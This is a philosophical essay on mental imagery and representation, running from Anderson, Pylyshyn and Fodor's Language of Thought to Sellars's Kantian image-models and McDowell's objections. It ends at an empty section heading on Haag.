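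In *Imagery, propositions, and the form of internal representations*, Kosslyn and Pomerantz (1977) had objected that there was no reason for a propositional system to rotate an object in small steps. It could turn the object upside down at once by swapping left with right and top with bottom. Anderson replied that there was no reason for a pictorial system to use small steps either, since a computer can calculate a half turn of a grid as quickly as a turn of one degree. He thought both sides were adding the small steps because they knew the experimental results.

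The argument has limits, most of which Anderson acknowledged. The rival format has to preserve every distinction in the original, so a list that omitted the lamp could not imitate the grid. The imitation may also require odd assumptions, such as that a system able to look up a position at once always counts up to it instead. Anderson accepted simplicity and efficiency as reasons to reject such a theory, and agreed that decisive physiological data could settle the matter. But he thought simplicity and efficiency might show at most that the mind has separate formats for visual and verbal information, not what those formats are.

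Hayes-Roth objected in *Distinguishing theories of representation* (1978) that Anderson's theorem does not support the conclusions Anderson drew from it, and listed five fallacies in the argument. Anderson defended the argument in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979).

The theorem seems right, but it weakens Kosslyn's view less than it first seems to. A functional space depends on how processes move through it. A system that always counts from 1 to 4 passes through 2 and 3 on the way from the cup to the book, so it already has part of such a space, even though its list has no entries for the empty squares. Anderson was sympathetic to the idea that the difference between two theories becomes almost meaningless when they match step for step. His argument is therefore more effective against claims about what the mind stores than against claims about how stored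 information and processes work together.

### Whether images come already interpreted

Pylyshyn had made a different objection in a 1973 paper, "What the Mind's Eye Tells the Mind's Brain". A raw picture is an array of light and dark, and something has to find the objects in it. Yet people can call up the light fixture in their dining room without searching through a series of pictures. When they forget part of a scene, they tend to lose a meaningful part such as a lamp, not a patch that cuts across several objects, like a corner torn off a photo. They may also remember which things were in a room but not where they were. Pylyshyn concluded that people store something already interpreted, more like a description than a picture.

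Kosslyn and Pomerantz answered that no serious student of imagery believed in a picture in the head. They compared an image to the product of perception, which has already been processed. Anderson thought this left it unclear what an image was, and that a theory of real pictures could meet the objection. He imagined someone who remembers a chess position as several small, overlapping pictures with verbal labels such as "knight attacks king". This person can find a picture by its label and forget one without forgetting the rest. Kosslyn and colleagues agreed that images need something like these labels. An image of John sitting could represent John, his head or his bent knees, and another image could not specify which, because it would be ambiguous in the same way.

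Images could therefore be interpreted and still be pictorial. But they might be only interpretations, a view that the psychologists Deborah Chambers and Daniel Reisberg attributed to Fodor, among others. They tested it in *Can mental images be ambiguous?* (1985) with figures such as the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. If someone sees the drawing as a duck and later pictures it, an image that preserves its shape should let them find the rabbit.

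In Chambers and Reisberg's four experiments, no participant saw the other animal in their mental image, even though they had practised with other ambiguous figures and some had especially vivid imagery. When the participants drew the figure from memory and looked at their drawings, they could see the other animal. They evidently remembered enough of the shape to draw it, but could not use that information to reinterpret the image.

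Finke, Pinker and Farah (1989), in *Reinterpreting Visual Patterns in Mental Imagery*, gave people an easier task. Participants heard instructions for building an image from familiar parts. They never saw the finished pattern, so they could not have noticed its other interpretation beforehand. In one experiment, 12 students superimposed or joined pairs such as H and X in their minds, and reported whatever else they could find in the image. Over 72 trials they reported 120 new geometric shapes, such as triangles, and 39 new letters, numbers or objects.

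In another experiment, the same students altered an image step by step and then named the result. Their later drawings showed that they had made the changes correctly in 43 trials, and they gave the intended answer in 25 of these. They never gave it in the 14 trials in which they had made the changes badly wrong. This suggests that they were using the image and not guessing from the instructions.

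To check further for guessing, Finke and colleagues asked 12 new students to predict the final pattern after every step. In one sequence, the students imagined a capital D, turned it 90 degrees to the left, and put a capital J underneath, which makes an umbrella. Nobody guessed correctly after the first step, and only 4% of guesses were right after the second. When students had built the pattern correctly, they identified it about 48% of the time.

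Of the 11 people who built the umbrella correctly, ten recognised it, and eight of nine recognised a musical note, but nobody recognised the yield sign or the clock face. This suggests that people can reinterpret some of the images they assemble correctly, but not all of them.

The umbrella result does refute the idea that an image is only a label for what it represents. The labels "D" and "J" don't imply an umbrella, so people must have had information about the letters' shapes. But that information need not have been in a picture. As Anderson's argument predicts, a suitable process could also find the umbrella from a detailed list of lines, curves and positions.

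Finke and colleagues suggest that the duck is so hard to turn into a rabbit because the two animals face different ways, so anyone who switches has to reassign the figure's front and top and the direction of its parts all at once. The umbrella required no such change, because the instructions already gave each part the right position and direction. The researchers also suggest that early stages of vision handle this kind of switch, and that a mental image may enter the visual system too late to trigger them, or fade before all its parts are available together.

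In *Mental images can be ambiguous*, Peterson, Kihlstrom and colleagues later identified conditions under which people can reverse the imagined duck-rabbit. They distinguish reversals that only reinterpret the parts of an image from those that also change its frame of reference, such as which side is the front. So the failures that Chambers and Reisberg observed show that some reinterpretations are difficult in imagery, not that an image has no shape left to reinterpret.

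## 1975–1976: Fodor's argument that thought needs sentences, and a defence of pictures

While psychologists were timing people as they used mental images, Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that nobody could think in images alone. He accepted that people have images and use them, but held that an image contributes to a thought only under a description, and that this description is in an inner language.

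### Thinking as computation over sentences

The language of thought hypothesis is that thinking consists of operations on sentences in an inner language, which philosophers often call Mentalese. These sentences are states of the brain, much as the text of a file is a state of a computer's disk. Someone who believes that the cup is left of the book has an inner sentence with that meaning, in a role where it can serve as a premise and guide action. The same sentence has a different role in someone who only hopes that the cup is left of the book.

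A computer can make valid inferences without understanding anything, because it responds to the form of its symbols. If it has the sentences "if A then B" and "A", it can match the symbols and add "B", which is true whenever the first two are. Fodor thought that brains do something similar, which would explain how a physical organ can reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of the hypothesis usually claim that Mentalese has counterparts of "not", "or" and "all", and so has logical form as well as compositionality.

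Fodor's main argument was that psychologists were already assuming such a language. For example, they explained a choice by supposing that a person represents the available actions, predicts their outcomes, ranks the outcomes and applies a rule. These steps are computations, and computations need representations to work on. Fodor saw no other remotely plausible kind of theory, and he wrote that "remotely plausible theories are better than no theories at all." The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the argument from "the only game in town" and notes that neural networks later became a serious rival. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn argued instead from features of thought such as its systematicity.

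Dennett raised an objection in a review of the book. The designer of a chess program had said that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early", although none of that program's representations had this content. Fodor's later answer, which also matters for images, was that a system has to represent the things it reasons about, such as positions on the board, but can follow rules that are only implicit in how it works.

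### Learning a first language

Fodor also argued that children could not learn to speak unless they already had an inner language. He thought that learning a word means forming hypotheses about what it applies to and testing them against examples. To learn a predicate *P*, such as "red", a child has to arrive at a rule like this:

*"P" is true of a thing x if and only if x is G.*

To hypothesise this rule, the child must already have an inner predicate *G* that applies to the same things as *P*. So people can learn a first language only if they already have another that can express as much. If they had to learn that one in the same way, they would need a third. Fodor concluded that the inner language is innate, like the machine language built into a computer. Wittgenstein had criticised Augustine for describing a child learning to speak as if it were a foreigner who already had another language,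 but Fodor replied that Augustine was right.

The child does not need a separate innate symbol for every word, because it could build *bachelor* from *unmarried* and *man*. But few words have definitions like this, so the argument seems to imply that even the concept of a carburettor is innate. Fodor came to accept a strong form of this conclusion, while many others rejected his account of learning because of it. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the psychologist Susan Carey, for instance, argued in 2009 that people can learn concepts without testing hypotheses.

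### Why an image of John is not yet a thought about him

If thinking needs a medium, the medium might be images. Fodor first set aside systems in which pictures only replace words, because a sentence with a small portrait in place of the name "John" is still a sentence. He took seriously the rival view that a whole thought is a picture, and that the thought is true if the world resembles the picture.

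Suppose that thinking that John is fat consists in having an image of John with a bulging stomach. The image also gives John some height and posture. If it shows him tall and standing, it matches the thoughts that he is tall and that he is standing equally well. Choosing a different image for "John is tall" does not help, since John will have some girth in that one too. The sentence "John is fat" avoids the problem by leaving out his height and posture. According to Burnston (2020), in *Fodor on imagistic mental representations*, Fodor thought that sentences can have such definite contents because they do not resemble what they are about.

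Fodor also used Wittgenstein's example of a picture of a man on a hill, who could be climbing up or sliding down backwards. He concluded that pictures "aren't the kind of things that can have truth-values" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Language of Thought Hypothesis*). We get something true or false only when we add a description, such as that the man is climbing.

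One might reply that the picture at least represents an arrangement of shapes, whatever the man is doing. Someone who pictures the duck-rabbit might likewise be imagining an oval with two long points, and neither animal. Langland-Hassan reconstructs Fodor's answer in *On the Ambiguity of Imagery and Particularity of Imaginings*. Fodor used a figure he called "a pinwheel sort of thing", which looks flat at first, but which people can see as a cube with some prompting. Suppose you form a mental image of the pinwheel before you notice the cube. Your image already resembles a cube, but you are not yet imagining one. So resemblance does not determine even which shape an image represents.

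Fodor's solution was that "what refer are not images, but images-under-descriptions". The description determines part of what an image represents, but the image's own shape still matters. Chambers and Reisberg later tested a stronger view, on which an image is nothing but an interpretation. Fodor's view also allows an image to be sketchy, like Dennett's imagined tiger, because the description can specify that the animal is striped.

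### What Fodor allowed images to do

Fodor thought the experiments of the time supported the existence of images. In one that Burnston describes, people mentally traced an imagined figure and answered questions about it. Answering by pointing to visual targets interfered with the task more than answering aloud did. When the questions were about words they had heard, the pattern reversed. In another experiment, people heard "capital P" and then said whether a letter on a screen matched. Fodor found it natural to suppose that they built an image of the letter while they waited and compared it with the display. He also noted that people can use a picture to specify something that is hard to put into words, as when someone points at a photo and says, "I'm looking for someone taller than this."

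Burnston argues that Fodor's other commitments make such images redundant. If every mental process works on sentences, one process has to request the image and describe what it should contain, and another has to translate the result back into sentences. The first process could pass its description directly to the second without using an image.

Anyone who makes this objection has to explain why diagrams help. Burnston discusses a problem about weights and pulleys that the cognitive scientists Jill Larkin and Herbert Simon used to compare two programs. One program had a list of sentences and had to search the whole list at each step. The other had the same information arranged by location, so it could find what it needed by moving along the ropes, which cut the number of search steps from 138 to seven. Burnston replies that a purely sentential system could choose this efficient method only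 if it already had the relevant information in sentences, and then it would not need to draw anything.

That reply underrates what drawing adds. A description can be enough to build an image without listing everything that someone can read off the image. In the experiment by Finke and colleagues, for example, people built an umbrella from the description "a turned D above a J". Whatever format they used for it, the umbrella had a use that the description lacked, so it was not redundant.

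### Content or logical form?

The pinwheel shows that resemblance does not fix what an image represents, but it does not follow that a sentence must fix it. Langland-Hassan points out that the letters c-u-b-e do not fix what they stand for either. An English word gets its meaning from convention, and a word of Mentalese presumably gets its meaning from what causes it or from how the mind uses it. If an inner word can acquire meaning in this way without a second inner word to interpret it, so can an image. This is a strong reply to Fodor, who later defended a causal theory of what inner symbols mean.

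Sober reports experiments by the psychologist Julian Hochberg and colleagues with four hexagonal figures, each a possible projection of a cube. People tended to see two as cubes and two as flat patterns. Roughly, they saw whichever shape took less information to specify. A preference like this could be implicit in how the visual system works, like the chess program's tendency to bring out its queen. It could then determine whether an image represents a cube or a pinwheel without any inner sentence about cubes.

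The example of John is harder to answer. Causes might make an image an image of John, but they do not make it about his girth rather than his height. The image might represent everything it shows, so that it is true only if John is fat, tall and standing. In that case Fodor was wrong that pictures can't be true or false, at least once something makes the picture one of John. But he was right that this picture does not have the same content as "John is fat", because it would be false if John were fat but short.

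The thinker might instead pick out John's girth by how they use the image. Someone who wants to know whether John will fit through a narrow gate might compare only the imagined figure's width with the gate's. Fodor's own answer to Dennett implies that the mind need not represent the rule for this comparison. But this works only for processes that can access the image and make the comparison. To combine the information that John is fat with whatever else they believe, the thinker needs a state with that content alone. So Fodor has a good argument that images are not enough for general reasoning.

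It also shows that John's image lacks the grammatical form of a sentence, because no part of the image stands for fatness and nothing else. Fodor's 1975 examples do not cover negation or quantifiers, which logical form requires. According to Burnston, Fodor did not apply the argument to these until his book *LOT 2* (2008).

### Sober's sentences for pictures and Howell's reply

In 1976, Sober studied the logic of pictures by trying to translate them into sentences. For any picture *p*, he wrote *I(p)* for the sentence that people would infer from *p* if they relied only on their ability to understand pictures. The sentence for a portrait of Napoleon begins "There is a man wearing a three-cornered hat…" and leaves out his name, because people can understand a picture without knowing who is in it. In general, *I(p)* states that there are things of certain kinds, related in a certain way from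 some point of view.

These translations contain "there is" and "and", but no "not" or "or". As evidence about "or", Sober notes that people who look at the duck-rabbit see a duck and then a rabbit, and never an animal that is one or the other. Even "and" is only approximate. An operation + that joined pictures the way "and" joins sentences would satisfy

*I(p + q) = I(p) & I(q).*

Putting two pictures side by side comes close to conjunction, but the combined picture usually also represents one scene as being to the right of the other. It also gives meaning to the pictures' relative size, which had none while they were separate. The closest thing to implication is cropping, because a picture's content includes the content of each of its self-contained parts.

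If Sober is right, pictures can be true or false and have a small part of the logical form of language. But even on his account, some pictures have no exact translation into sentences. The ratio of two lengths in a picture can represent the ratio of two lengths in the world, and such ratios form a continuum, whereas a language has only as many sentences as there are whole numbers.

Robert Howell's *Ordinary Pictures, Mental Representations, and Logical Forms* (1976) replied to Sober, not Fodor, and directly followed Sober's article in *Synthese*. Howell agreed with Sober that the traditional objections to mental pictures fail and that the evidence for such pictures, as Sober presented it, was at best inconclusive. But he questioned Sober's account of what pictures are, including their content and logical form. He suggested that if this account was inadequate, Sober's reasons for not yet positing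 mental pictures might need to be reconsidered. This defends mental pictures only indirectly, because it weakens a case against them without offering evidence that they exist.

Two of the disputed points also bear on Fodor's argument. Howell doubted Sober's thesis, adapted from the eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley, that pictures are always specific in a way words are not. Fodor relies on something similar when he says that any image of John gives him some height. In its strongest form the thesis is false, as Sober saw, since a triangle in fog need not look like any definite kind of triangle. A close-up of John's stomach likewise leaves out his height and posture. But it still shows a stomach of a certain shape, and it may no longer show that the man is John. So a moderate version of the thesis survives, and Fodor needs only that version.

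Howell also disputed Sober's account of logical form. One difficulty with the account is that a translation has a form of its own. "It is 20 degrees" has a subject and a verb, but the column of mercury that indicates the temperature has neither. Similarly, *I(p)* may begin with "there is" even if nothing in *p* works as a quantifier. Howell (1974), in *The Logical Structure of Pictorial Representation*, had asked about the logical form of statements that a picture represents some object, rather than the form of the picture itself. Cropping is better evidence of a picture's structure, because people crop the picture and not a translation of it.

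### Imaginings with two kinds of part

Later philosophers kept part of Fodor's proposal without making images depend on sentences for all their content. On Langland-Hassan's view, a mental image has a content like that of the phrase "a bright red tomato", which describes a sort of thing but doesn't pick out any particular tomato. To imagine the one in your kitchen, you have to combine the image with another kind of representation that refers to that tomato.

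The argument starts from the observation that someone can use the same type of image to imagine Harry's new Corvette and Jennifer's, if the cars look alike. Langland-Hassan adds the principle that images with different contents are different types of image, so neither car can be part of the image's content. The principle is questionable, because photos of identical twins can be indistinguishable although each is of a different person. Munro and Strohminger, whom Langland-Hassan discusses, think mental images are like photos in this way. In their example, a visitor to Cambridge sees Trinity College, hears that it is King's, and later tries to imagine King's on fire. They think the visitor imagines Trinity, because the image came from there. Langland-Hassan thinks the visitor imagines King's with the wrong image.

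*Imaginative Attitudes*, Langland-Hassan's account of when imaginings are correct, proposes that images and language-like representations can both contribute to an imagining's content. Imagining can help someone find the shortest way home or leave them driving in circles, and a theory should explain the difference. An image of a street does not get a driver lost by itself, but if the driver combines it with a thought that picks out the next street on the left, and takes the combination as a judgement about what is there, that judgement can be wrong.

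The language-like part then acts as a subject and the image as a predicate, much as in Gregory's example of holding up a drawing and saying "This is my desk." The whole has propositional form and can serve as a premise, although the image alone cannot. How the two parts join is less clear. Burnston raises this problem for a related theory by the philosopher Peter Carruthers: a concept can occupy a position in a sentence, but it is unclear what position it could occupy in an image. It may be easier to suppose that an image can occupy the predicate's position in a sentence, but then the mind needs a way to use that image in inferences with ordinary predicates.

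### Where the inner sentences come from

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Sellars and Gilbert Harman modelled thoughts on sentences before Fodor did. In his story about Jones, Sellars treated thoughts as inner episodes with logical form, as Fodor did, and neither thought this required a non-physical mind. Fodor called "confusing mentalism with dualism" the "original sin of the Wittgensteinian tradition", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*.

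Fodor and Sellars disagreed about whether inner sentences come before public ones. For Fodor, a child who learns English is learning to express in it what the child could already think. Sellars explained thought by starting from speech. In *Meaning as Functional Classification*, he constructs a simplified position that he calls verbal behaviourism. On this position, having the thought that *p* occur to you is, in the primary sense, saying "*p*". In a secondary sense, it is a short-lived tendency to say "*p*", which may be blocked. Sellars's fuller theory adds the inner episodes that Jones posits, but he still held that people acquire the capacity for thoughts with a sentence-like structure as they learn to talk.

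Part of the contrast is only apparent. Fodor could accept that people first described thoughts by comparing them with speech, since we may discover something through its effects. Jones's story describes how people acquired the concept of a thought, and does not by itself show that people need language before they can think.

The real conflict between Sellars and Fodor is about learning. In "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954), Sellars had considered a regress like Fodor's: if learning a language meant learning to obey its rules, the learner would need another language to understand them in. Sellars avoided the regress by denying that beginners obey rules. In his account, adults who know the rules encourage some of a child's utterances and correct others until the child's speech follows the right patterns. The child comes to understand the rules as rules only later.

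Fodor could reply that corrections cover only a few examples, so something in the child must determine how it will use "red" for things it has never seen. That is true, but the child might have an inborn tendency to group some things together without representing the grouping in a hypothesis. Fodor's distinction between explicit and implicit rules helps Sellars here. But Sellars still has to explain how training by correction could enable a child to use "not" and "all" in inferences to new cases.

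The disagreement affects how a child who cannot yet talk could use an image. On Fodor's view, the child could use it under any description that the child's innate language can express. Sellars could allow that the child has simple states that refer to things and characterise them, as he later did for animals, but the child could not use a description involving "not" or "all" until it learned to speak.

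## 1978: Sellars on why perceptual images lack the form of a judgement

In *The Role of Imagination in Kant's Theory of Experience* (1978), Sellars argued that perceptual images lack the form of a judgement. Immanuel Kant had argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that knowledge of objects requires both sensibility, the capacity to receive sensations from objects that affect us, and understanding, the capacity to think about those objects with concepts. Kant placed imagination between the two and remarked that no psychologist had yet seen that it is "a necessary ingredient of perception itself."

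Sellars was interpreting Kant, but he also thought much of the resulting account was true, and he supported it with his own examples. The account's main idea, the image-model, came late in his work. Haag (2017), in *Analytic Kantianism*, finds no image-models in *Science and Metaphysics*, although a 1967 essay already mentions "drawing" a cube in thought according to a rule. Parra Jiménez (2023), in *Sellarsian image-models and Kantian Imagination*, dates several of the passages discussed below to 1968, but they come from the 1978 essay.

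### The white inside an apple

When we look at a red apple, light reaches us only from the near side of its skin, yet we seem to see a whole apple. In §21 Sellars separates what we see, what we see it *as*, and what we see *of* it. We see an apple, and we see it *as* red all the way round, with cool white flesh inside. But all we see *of* it is the red on the near side.

Philosophers now call this the problem of perceptual presence, and *Perceptual knowledge, representation and imagination* traces one solution from Kant to Sellars and Peter Strawson. Sellars holds in §20 that the white of the inside is "bodily present in the experience" because we imagine it. He rejects the simpler solution that we merely believe the inside is white, because we can believe in something without its being present to us in any way.

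When you see an apple, what you believe about it can probably differ from how you imagine it. If a grocer you trust says he has dyed its flesh blue, you may believe him, still see the apple as an ordinary one, and be startled when you cut it open.

Many people would deny that they are aware of anything white when they look at an apple. Sachs grants that we may not find the white by introspection, and says our awareness of it consists in expectations about what we would sense if we bit into the apple. This makes Sellars's claim easier to accept but also weaker, since Sellars thought the white was present as a colour, and an expectation of white need not contain anything white. Sachs also proposes that sensorimotor abilities, which link our movements to changes in what we sense, play the role Sellars gave to imagination. If so, we could explain why the apple seems complete without supposing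 that we build an image of its inside.

### How imagination builds a model

Sellars distinguishes imaging from imagining. To image something is to have an image with colours, shapes and other sensible qualities, while to imagine it is also to apply concepts to it, so imagining always includes some thinking. §23 likewise describes perceiving as "an intimate blend of sensing and imaging and conceptualization". His claim that logical form is missing concerns only the image.

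In §24 Sellars applies this to the apple. The perceiver has a single structure that consists of a sensed half-shell of red, an imaged volume of white inside it, and an imaged volume of juiciness that fills the same space as the white. The perceiver conceptualises the whole as a cool, juicy, red apple. The perceiver can conceive of its being an apple, which involves causal properties such as the ability to rot, but cannot sense or image it.

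Sellars calls the structure an image-model. According to §25, imagination constructs it in response to retinal stimulation, guided partly by sensory input and partly by "background beliefs, memories and expectations". The red of the near side comes from the senses, while memories of other apples help to supply the white. Sachs, citing the philosopher Paul Coates, notes that such models also prepare us for what we will sense next, so that as you turn the apple you are ready for more red.

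Sellars thought the sensory input consisted of sensations, which are states of the perceiver that have no conceptual content and that we are never aware of as such. He had posited them in *Science and Metaphysics* to explain why people can have the same thought when they misperceive something as when they perceive correctly. People think of something red and rectangular when they see a red rectangle in normal conditions, but they can also do so when they see a different object in abnormal conditions, such as a white card under a red lamp. Sellars inferred that both situations involve the same kind of sensation, which leads perceivers to the same thought even though the objects differ.

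Sensations also explain why we cannot see whatever we please. Sachs points out that in dreams and daydreams, imagination constructs models the same way it does in perception, but the senses no longer guide it.

### Points of view and recipes

An image-model always presents its object from a point of view. Sachs adds that imagination must therefore construct a model of the perceiver's own body along with the model of the object. The concept of an apple, however, does not include a point of view, since an apple has a near side only relative to a viewer. This is why Sellars distinguishes, in §29, between objects as imagination conceives of them and the image-models it constructs.

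A concept without a viewpoint must somehow guide the construction of a model that has one. Kant's solution was the schema, a general procedure by which imagination provides a concept with an image. He observed that no single image is adequate to the concept of a triangle, because it would show only one particular kind of triangle, whereas a procedure can cover every kind. Sellars compares a schema to a set of recipes. The concept of a dog, together with the concept of a perceiver who can move around, implies a family of recipes for constructing models of a perceiver facing a dog.

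The recipes for a square-based pyramid are easier to spell out. From directly above, it looks like a square with both diagonals drawn in. A perceiver facing one side sees a single triangle, and one facing an edge sees two triangles that meet along a line. The concept of a pyramid implies which views go together and how the view changes as the perceiver walks round, but it is not itself one of those views.

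This resembles Kosslyn's theory of a display generated from long-term memory, published at about the same time. But Kosslyn wanted to explain response times, while Sellars wanted to know what an image could contribute to thought. Sellars's models also have far sides and insides, so in that respect they are more like the solid objects that people seemed to rotate in Shepard and Metzler's experiment than like photos.

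### The red pyramid and its two representations

According to Sellars, when someone looks at a red pyramid with an edge towards them, imagination produces both an image-model of a red pyramid facing them edgewise and a thought, which he expresses as "this red pyramid facing me edgewise".

Sellars calls the thought an intuition, the usual translation of Kant's *Anschauung*. Redding's *Wilfrid Sellars's Disambiguation of Kant's "Intuition"* starts from Sellars's remark that Kant's notion is "Janus-faced". Kant contrasts intuitions with concepts, because an intuition represents an individual and a concept is general. But he also connects intuitions with what we passively receive through the senses. Sellars calls what we receive sensations, and uses "intuitions" for thoughts about individuals, which we form by using concepts.

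An intuition has the form of a demonstrative phrase. "This pyramid" can be the subject of a judgement, as in "This pyramid is made of stone", but it is not itself a judgement, since nobody can agree or disagree with it. Sellars takes the full sentence to amount to "This is a pyramid and it is made of stone", so the phrase contains, in compressed form, what "This is a pyramid" states. He writes in §48 that an intuition's role is to bring a particular object before the mind for its consideration. In 1968 he had compared perceptual taking to believing *in* something, as opposed to believing *that* something is the case.

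The intuition can have this grammar because, on Sellars's reading of Kant, the imagination that produces it is the understanding, the same capacity that forms judgements, working in a special way. Sellars's account differs from Langland-Hassan's, in which a language-like element picks out an object and an image describes it. In Sellars's example, "this" picks out the object and "red pyramid" describes it, so the image-model doesn't need to serve as a predicate.

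### The argument about categorial form

Kant's categories are the most general concepts that we apply to objects, such as substance and attribute, or cause and effect. Sellars argues that nobody could abstract them from sensations or images in the way that a child might acquire the concept of red by noticing what several red things have in common.

Sellars begins in §§39–40 by describing categories as grammatical classifications, which sort the "grammatical structures and functions of Mentalese." Mentalese here means inner sentences that he models on speech, not Fodor's innate language. Among the categories, substance and attribute correspond to the form "S is P", causality to "X implies Y", and actuality to "that-p is true".

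These forms are more general than the categories, because we also use them to think about numbers. In §§44–45 Sellars describes three levels, each related to the next as a genus is to its species. The forms of judgement apply to any subject matter. Kant's pure categories are the same forms specialised to thought about objects, whether or not those objects are in space and time. The full categories are specialised further, to objects in space and time.

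An image-model has a structure too, which we can describe with words for perceptible qualities and relations, such as "red" and "on top of". Sellars calls this its empirical structure and denies that it is also a logical structure. "Not", "or", "all" and "some" are features of judgements, he says, and image-models have no such features. Nor do they have any other grammatical structure. We can set out his argument in steps:

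1. The categories are the most general grammatical forms of thoughts about objects in space and time.
2. An intuition is a demonstrative thought, such as "this red pyramid", and has a grammatical form.
3. So intuitions have categorial form.
4. Sensations and image-models have only perceptible or sensory qualities and relations, and none of these is a grammatical form.
5. So sensations and image-models do not have categorial form.
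6. We can abstract from a thing only a form that the thing has.
7. So we cannot abstract the categories from sensations or image-models, although we can find them in intuitions.

In §52, Sellars contrasts intuitions with sensations and images. He adds that Kant uses "synthesis", his word for combining representations, for both constructing image-models and forming intuitions. A reader who misses this double use might think that whatever imagination combines has categorial form.

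His three examples of categories can be used to test step 4. In a model of a red pyramid, red covers the pyramid's surface. Someone with this model could think "this red pyramid", in which the pyramid is the thing and red is its attribute, or "this pyramid-shaped expanse of red", in which the roles are reversed. The model therefore does not settle which is the thing and which the attribute. A series of models could show a flame touching paper and then smoke, but not that the smoke had to follow. As for actuality, a vivid dream of a pyramid might involve the same model as seeing one, although a pyramid is actually there only when one is seen.

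| | Image-model | Intuition | Judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example | a red pyramid as it looks edgewise | "this red pyramid" | "This pyramid is red" |
| Has a point of view | yes | only if a phrase such as "facing me" adds one | only if a phrase adds one |
| Has categorial form | no | yes | yes |
| Can serve as a premise | no | no, but it can be the subject of one | yes |

Sellars also had a reason to reject abstraction that does not depend on step 4. In his Carus Lectures, published in 1981, he attacks the principle that anyone who is directly aware of something in a certain category is aware of it *as* belonging to that category. He calls this the most basic form of the Myth of the Given. He denies that the categorial structure of the world, if it has one, imposes itself on the mind "as a seal imposes an image on melted wax". By the same reasoning, even if images did have categorial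 form, having an image would not by itself make someone aware of that form.

The argument rests partly on definitions. If categories are grammatical forms, and an image-model is by definition the part of perception that is not a thought, we can derive step 5 without examining an image. Sellars still has to show that perception has such a part, and that no arrangement of colours and shapes can do what grammar does. He has a good case for "not", "or" and "all", which were also a problem for the grid drawing, but a weaker one for "S is P". A bold name in Jumblese characterises its bearer without a predicate, and perhaps a red pyramid in an image-model could do something similar. So the argument makes it likely that image-models lack logical form, but it does not rule out propositional form.

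It also starts from a description of what seeing is like for the perceiver, which cannot show what format the brain uses.

### Whether a conceptual recipe makes a conceptual image

An obvious objection to step 4 is that if the concept of a pyramid guides the model's construction throughout, the model might be expected to inherit the concept's form.

Ordinary recipes suggest that something made by following a conceptual recipe need not have conceptual form itself. A recipe for bread may include "if the dough is dry, add water" and "do not open the oven for twenty minutes." No part of the loaf means "if" or "not", though the loaf would have turned out differently without those instructions. But when someone follows written instructions for composing a letter of resignation, the product does consist of sentences. So following a conceptual recipe doesn't determine whether the product has conceptual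 form. That depends on what the maker works with and how people can use the result. In Sellars's account, imagination works with sensible qualities in a spatial arrangement, so the recipe produces something with colour and shape.

The recipe can still affect every part of the model. For example, people can see Fodor's pinwheel figure as either a pinwheel or a cube. The recipe for a pinwheel produces a flat model, with all its spokes at the same distance, while the recipe for a cube produces a model with depth, in which some corners are nearer than others. Fodor thought that a description determines what an image is an image of. For Sellars, the concept also helps to determine which image gets built. But the difference between the two models is spatial, and neither has a subject or a predicate.

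A critic could reply, following Anderson, that what a representation does depends on the process that uses it. If a perceiver goes directly from the red in the model to conclusions about the object, such as that it will be easy to find in the grass, then the red functions rather like a predicate. Sellars gives this role to the intuition, but the critic may suspect that he merely stipulates this.

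His division of labour has some independent support. Someone who keeps looking at the pyramid can think "this red pyramid", then "this stone pyramid", then "this pyramid that I saw yesterday", while the view stays the same. If the model can also stay the same while the thoughts change, it is not identical with any of them. Fodor's image of John also fits several thoughts. However, this shows only that the model and the thoughts are distinct. The model might have some more basic form that all these thoughts draw on.

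Sachs thinks that a creature without the concept of an apple could imagine the white inside on seeing the red skin, because expecting white does not require understanding what apples are and do. This is plausible for an animal that has bitten into many apples. The claim supports step 4, since an image cannot get its grammatical form from a concept that the creature lacks. But it also suggests that recipes do not come only from concepts, and that habit could sometimes guide the construction of an image just as well. Sellars's account would then describe people who have concepts, and would need an addition for creatures that do not.

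### McDowell's objection

The Pittsburgh philosopher John McDowell learned much from Sellars but rejects the idea that perception has a sensory part and a conceptual part. He relies on Kant's statement that the same function gives unity to the representations in a judgement and to those in an intuition.

In his 1990s lectures on Sellars and Kant, McDowell held that seeing that there is a red cube in front of you involves the same conceptual capacities as judging that there is, joined in the same way. You exercise these capacities freely when you judge, but the cube activates them involuntarily when you see it. McDowell added that having an intuition of the cube and seeing that it is there are the same event described in two ways. On this view, the intuition has the full content of a judgement.

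At that time McDowell thought that Sellars, too, allowed concepts to shape sensory consciousness itself. He withdrew this reading in "Sensory Consciousness in Kant and Sellars" (2008), which, as Haag recounts, takes image-models into account. There McDowell described experience in Sellars's theory as an "amalgam". Understanding supplies a recipe, sensibility supplies the material, and the claim about the world belongs to a separate thought. McDowell wanted a single state that is both sensory and a thought. In *Sellars vs. McDowell on the Structure of Sensory Consciousness*, deVries recalls that McDowell had also called Sellars's sensations "idle wheels". If a red cube can itself lead us to think of a red cube, an inner sensation seems to have nothing to do.

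If McDowell is right, nothing in perception fits Sellars's description of an image-model, and step 4 of the argument is about something that does not exist. But his conclusion does not follow from the premise that seeing and judging use the same capacities, since people also use the same knowledge to draw a scene and to describe it. Even if seeing and judging had identical contents, they could still differ in format.

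Against the objection that sensations are idle wheels, Sellars can point to the white card under the red lamp. The card is not red, so its colour alone doesn't explain why people think of something red. McDowell could answer, without appealing to a conscious sensation, that light from the card affects the eye as light from a red card would, and that this causes people to use the concept *red* by mistake. They therefore disagree about whether sensations belong to experience or only to the chain of causes leading to it, and the example does not settle this.

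McDowell later gave up the view that intuitions have propositional content. In "Avoiding the Myth of the Given", he holds that their content is conceptual but not articulated, meaning the perceiver has not yet divided it into the parts that a judgement would have. The perceiver can then pick out a part, such as the cube's colour, and use it in a judgement. So McDowell came to agree with Sellars that a perceptual intuition lacks the form of a judgement, though he still denied that perception contains a separate sensory image.

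*Crossing the line* treats imagination as a possible middle position between McDowell, who fuses concepts with intuitions, and Robert Brandom, another philosopher influenced by Sellars, who does without intuitions. Sellars's image-models fit this position if concepts shape them but they remain distinct from thoughts.

### Haag's defence of image-models

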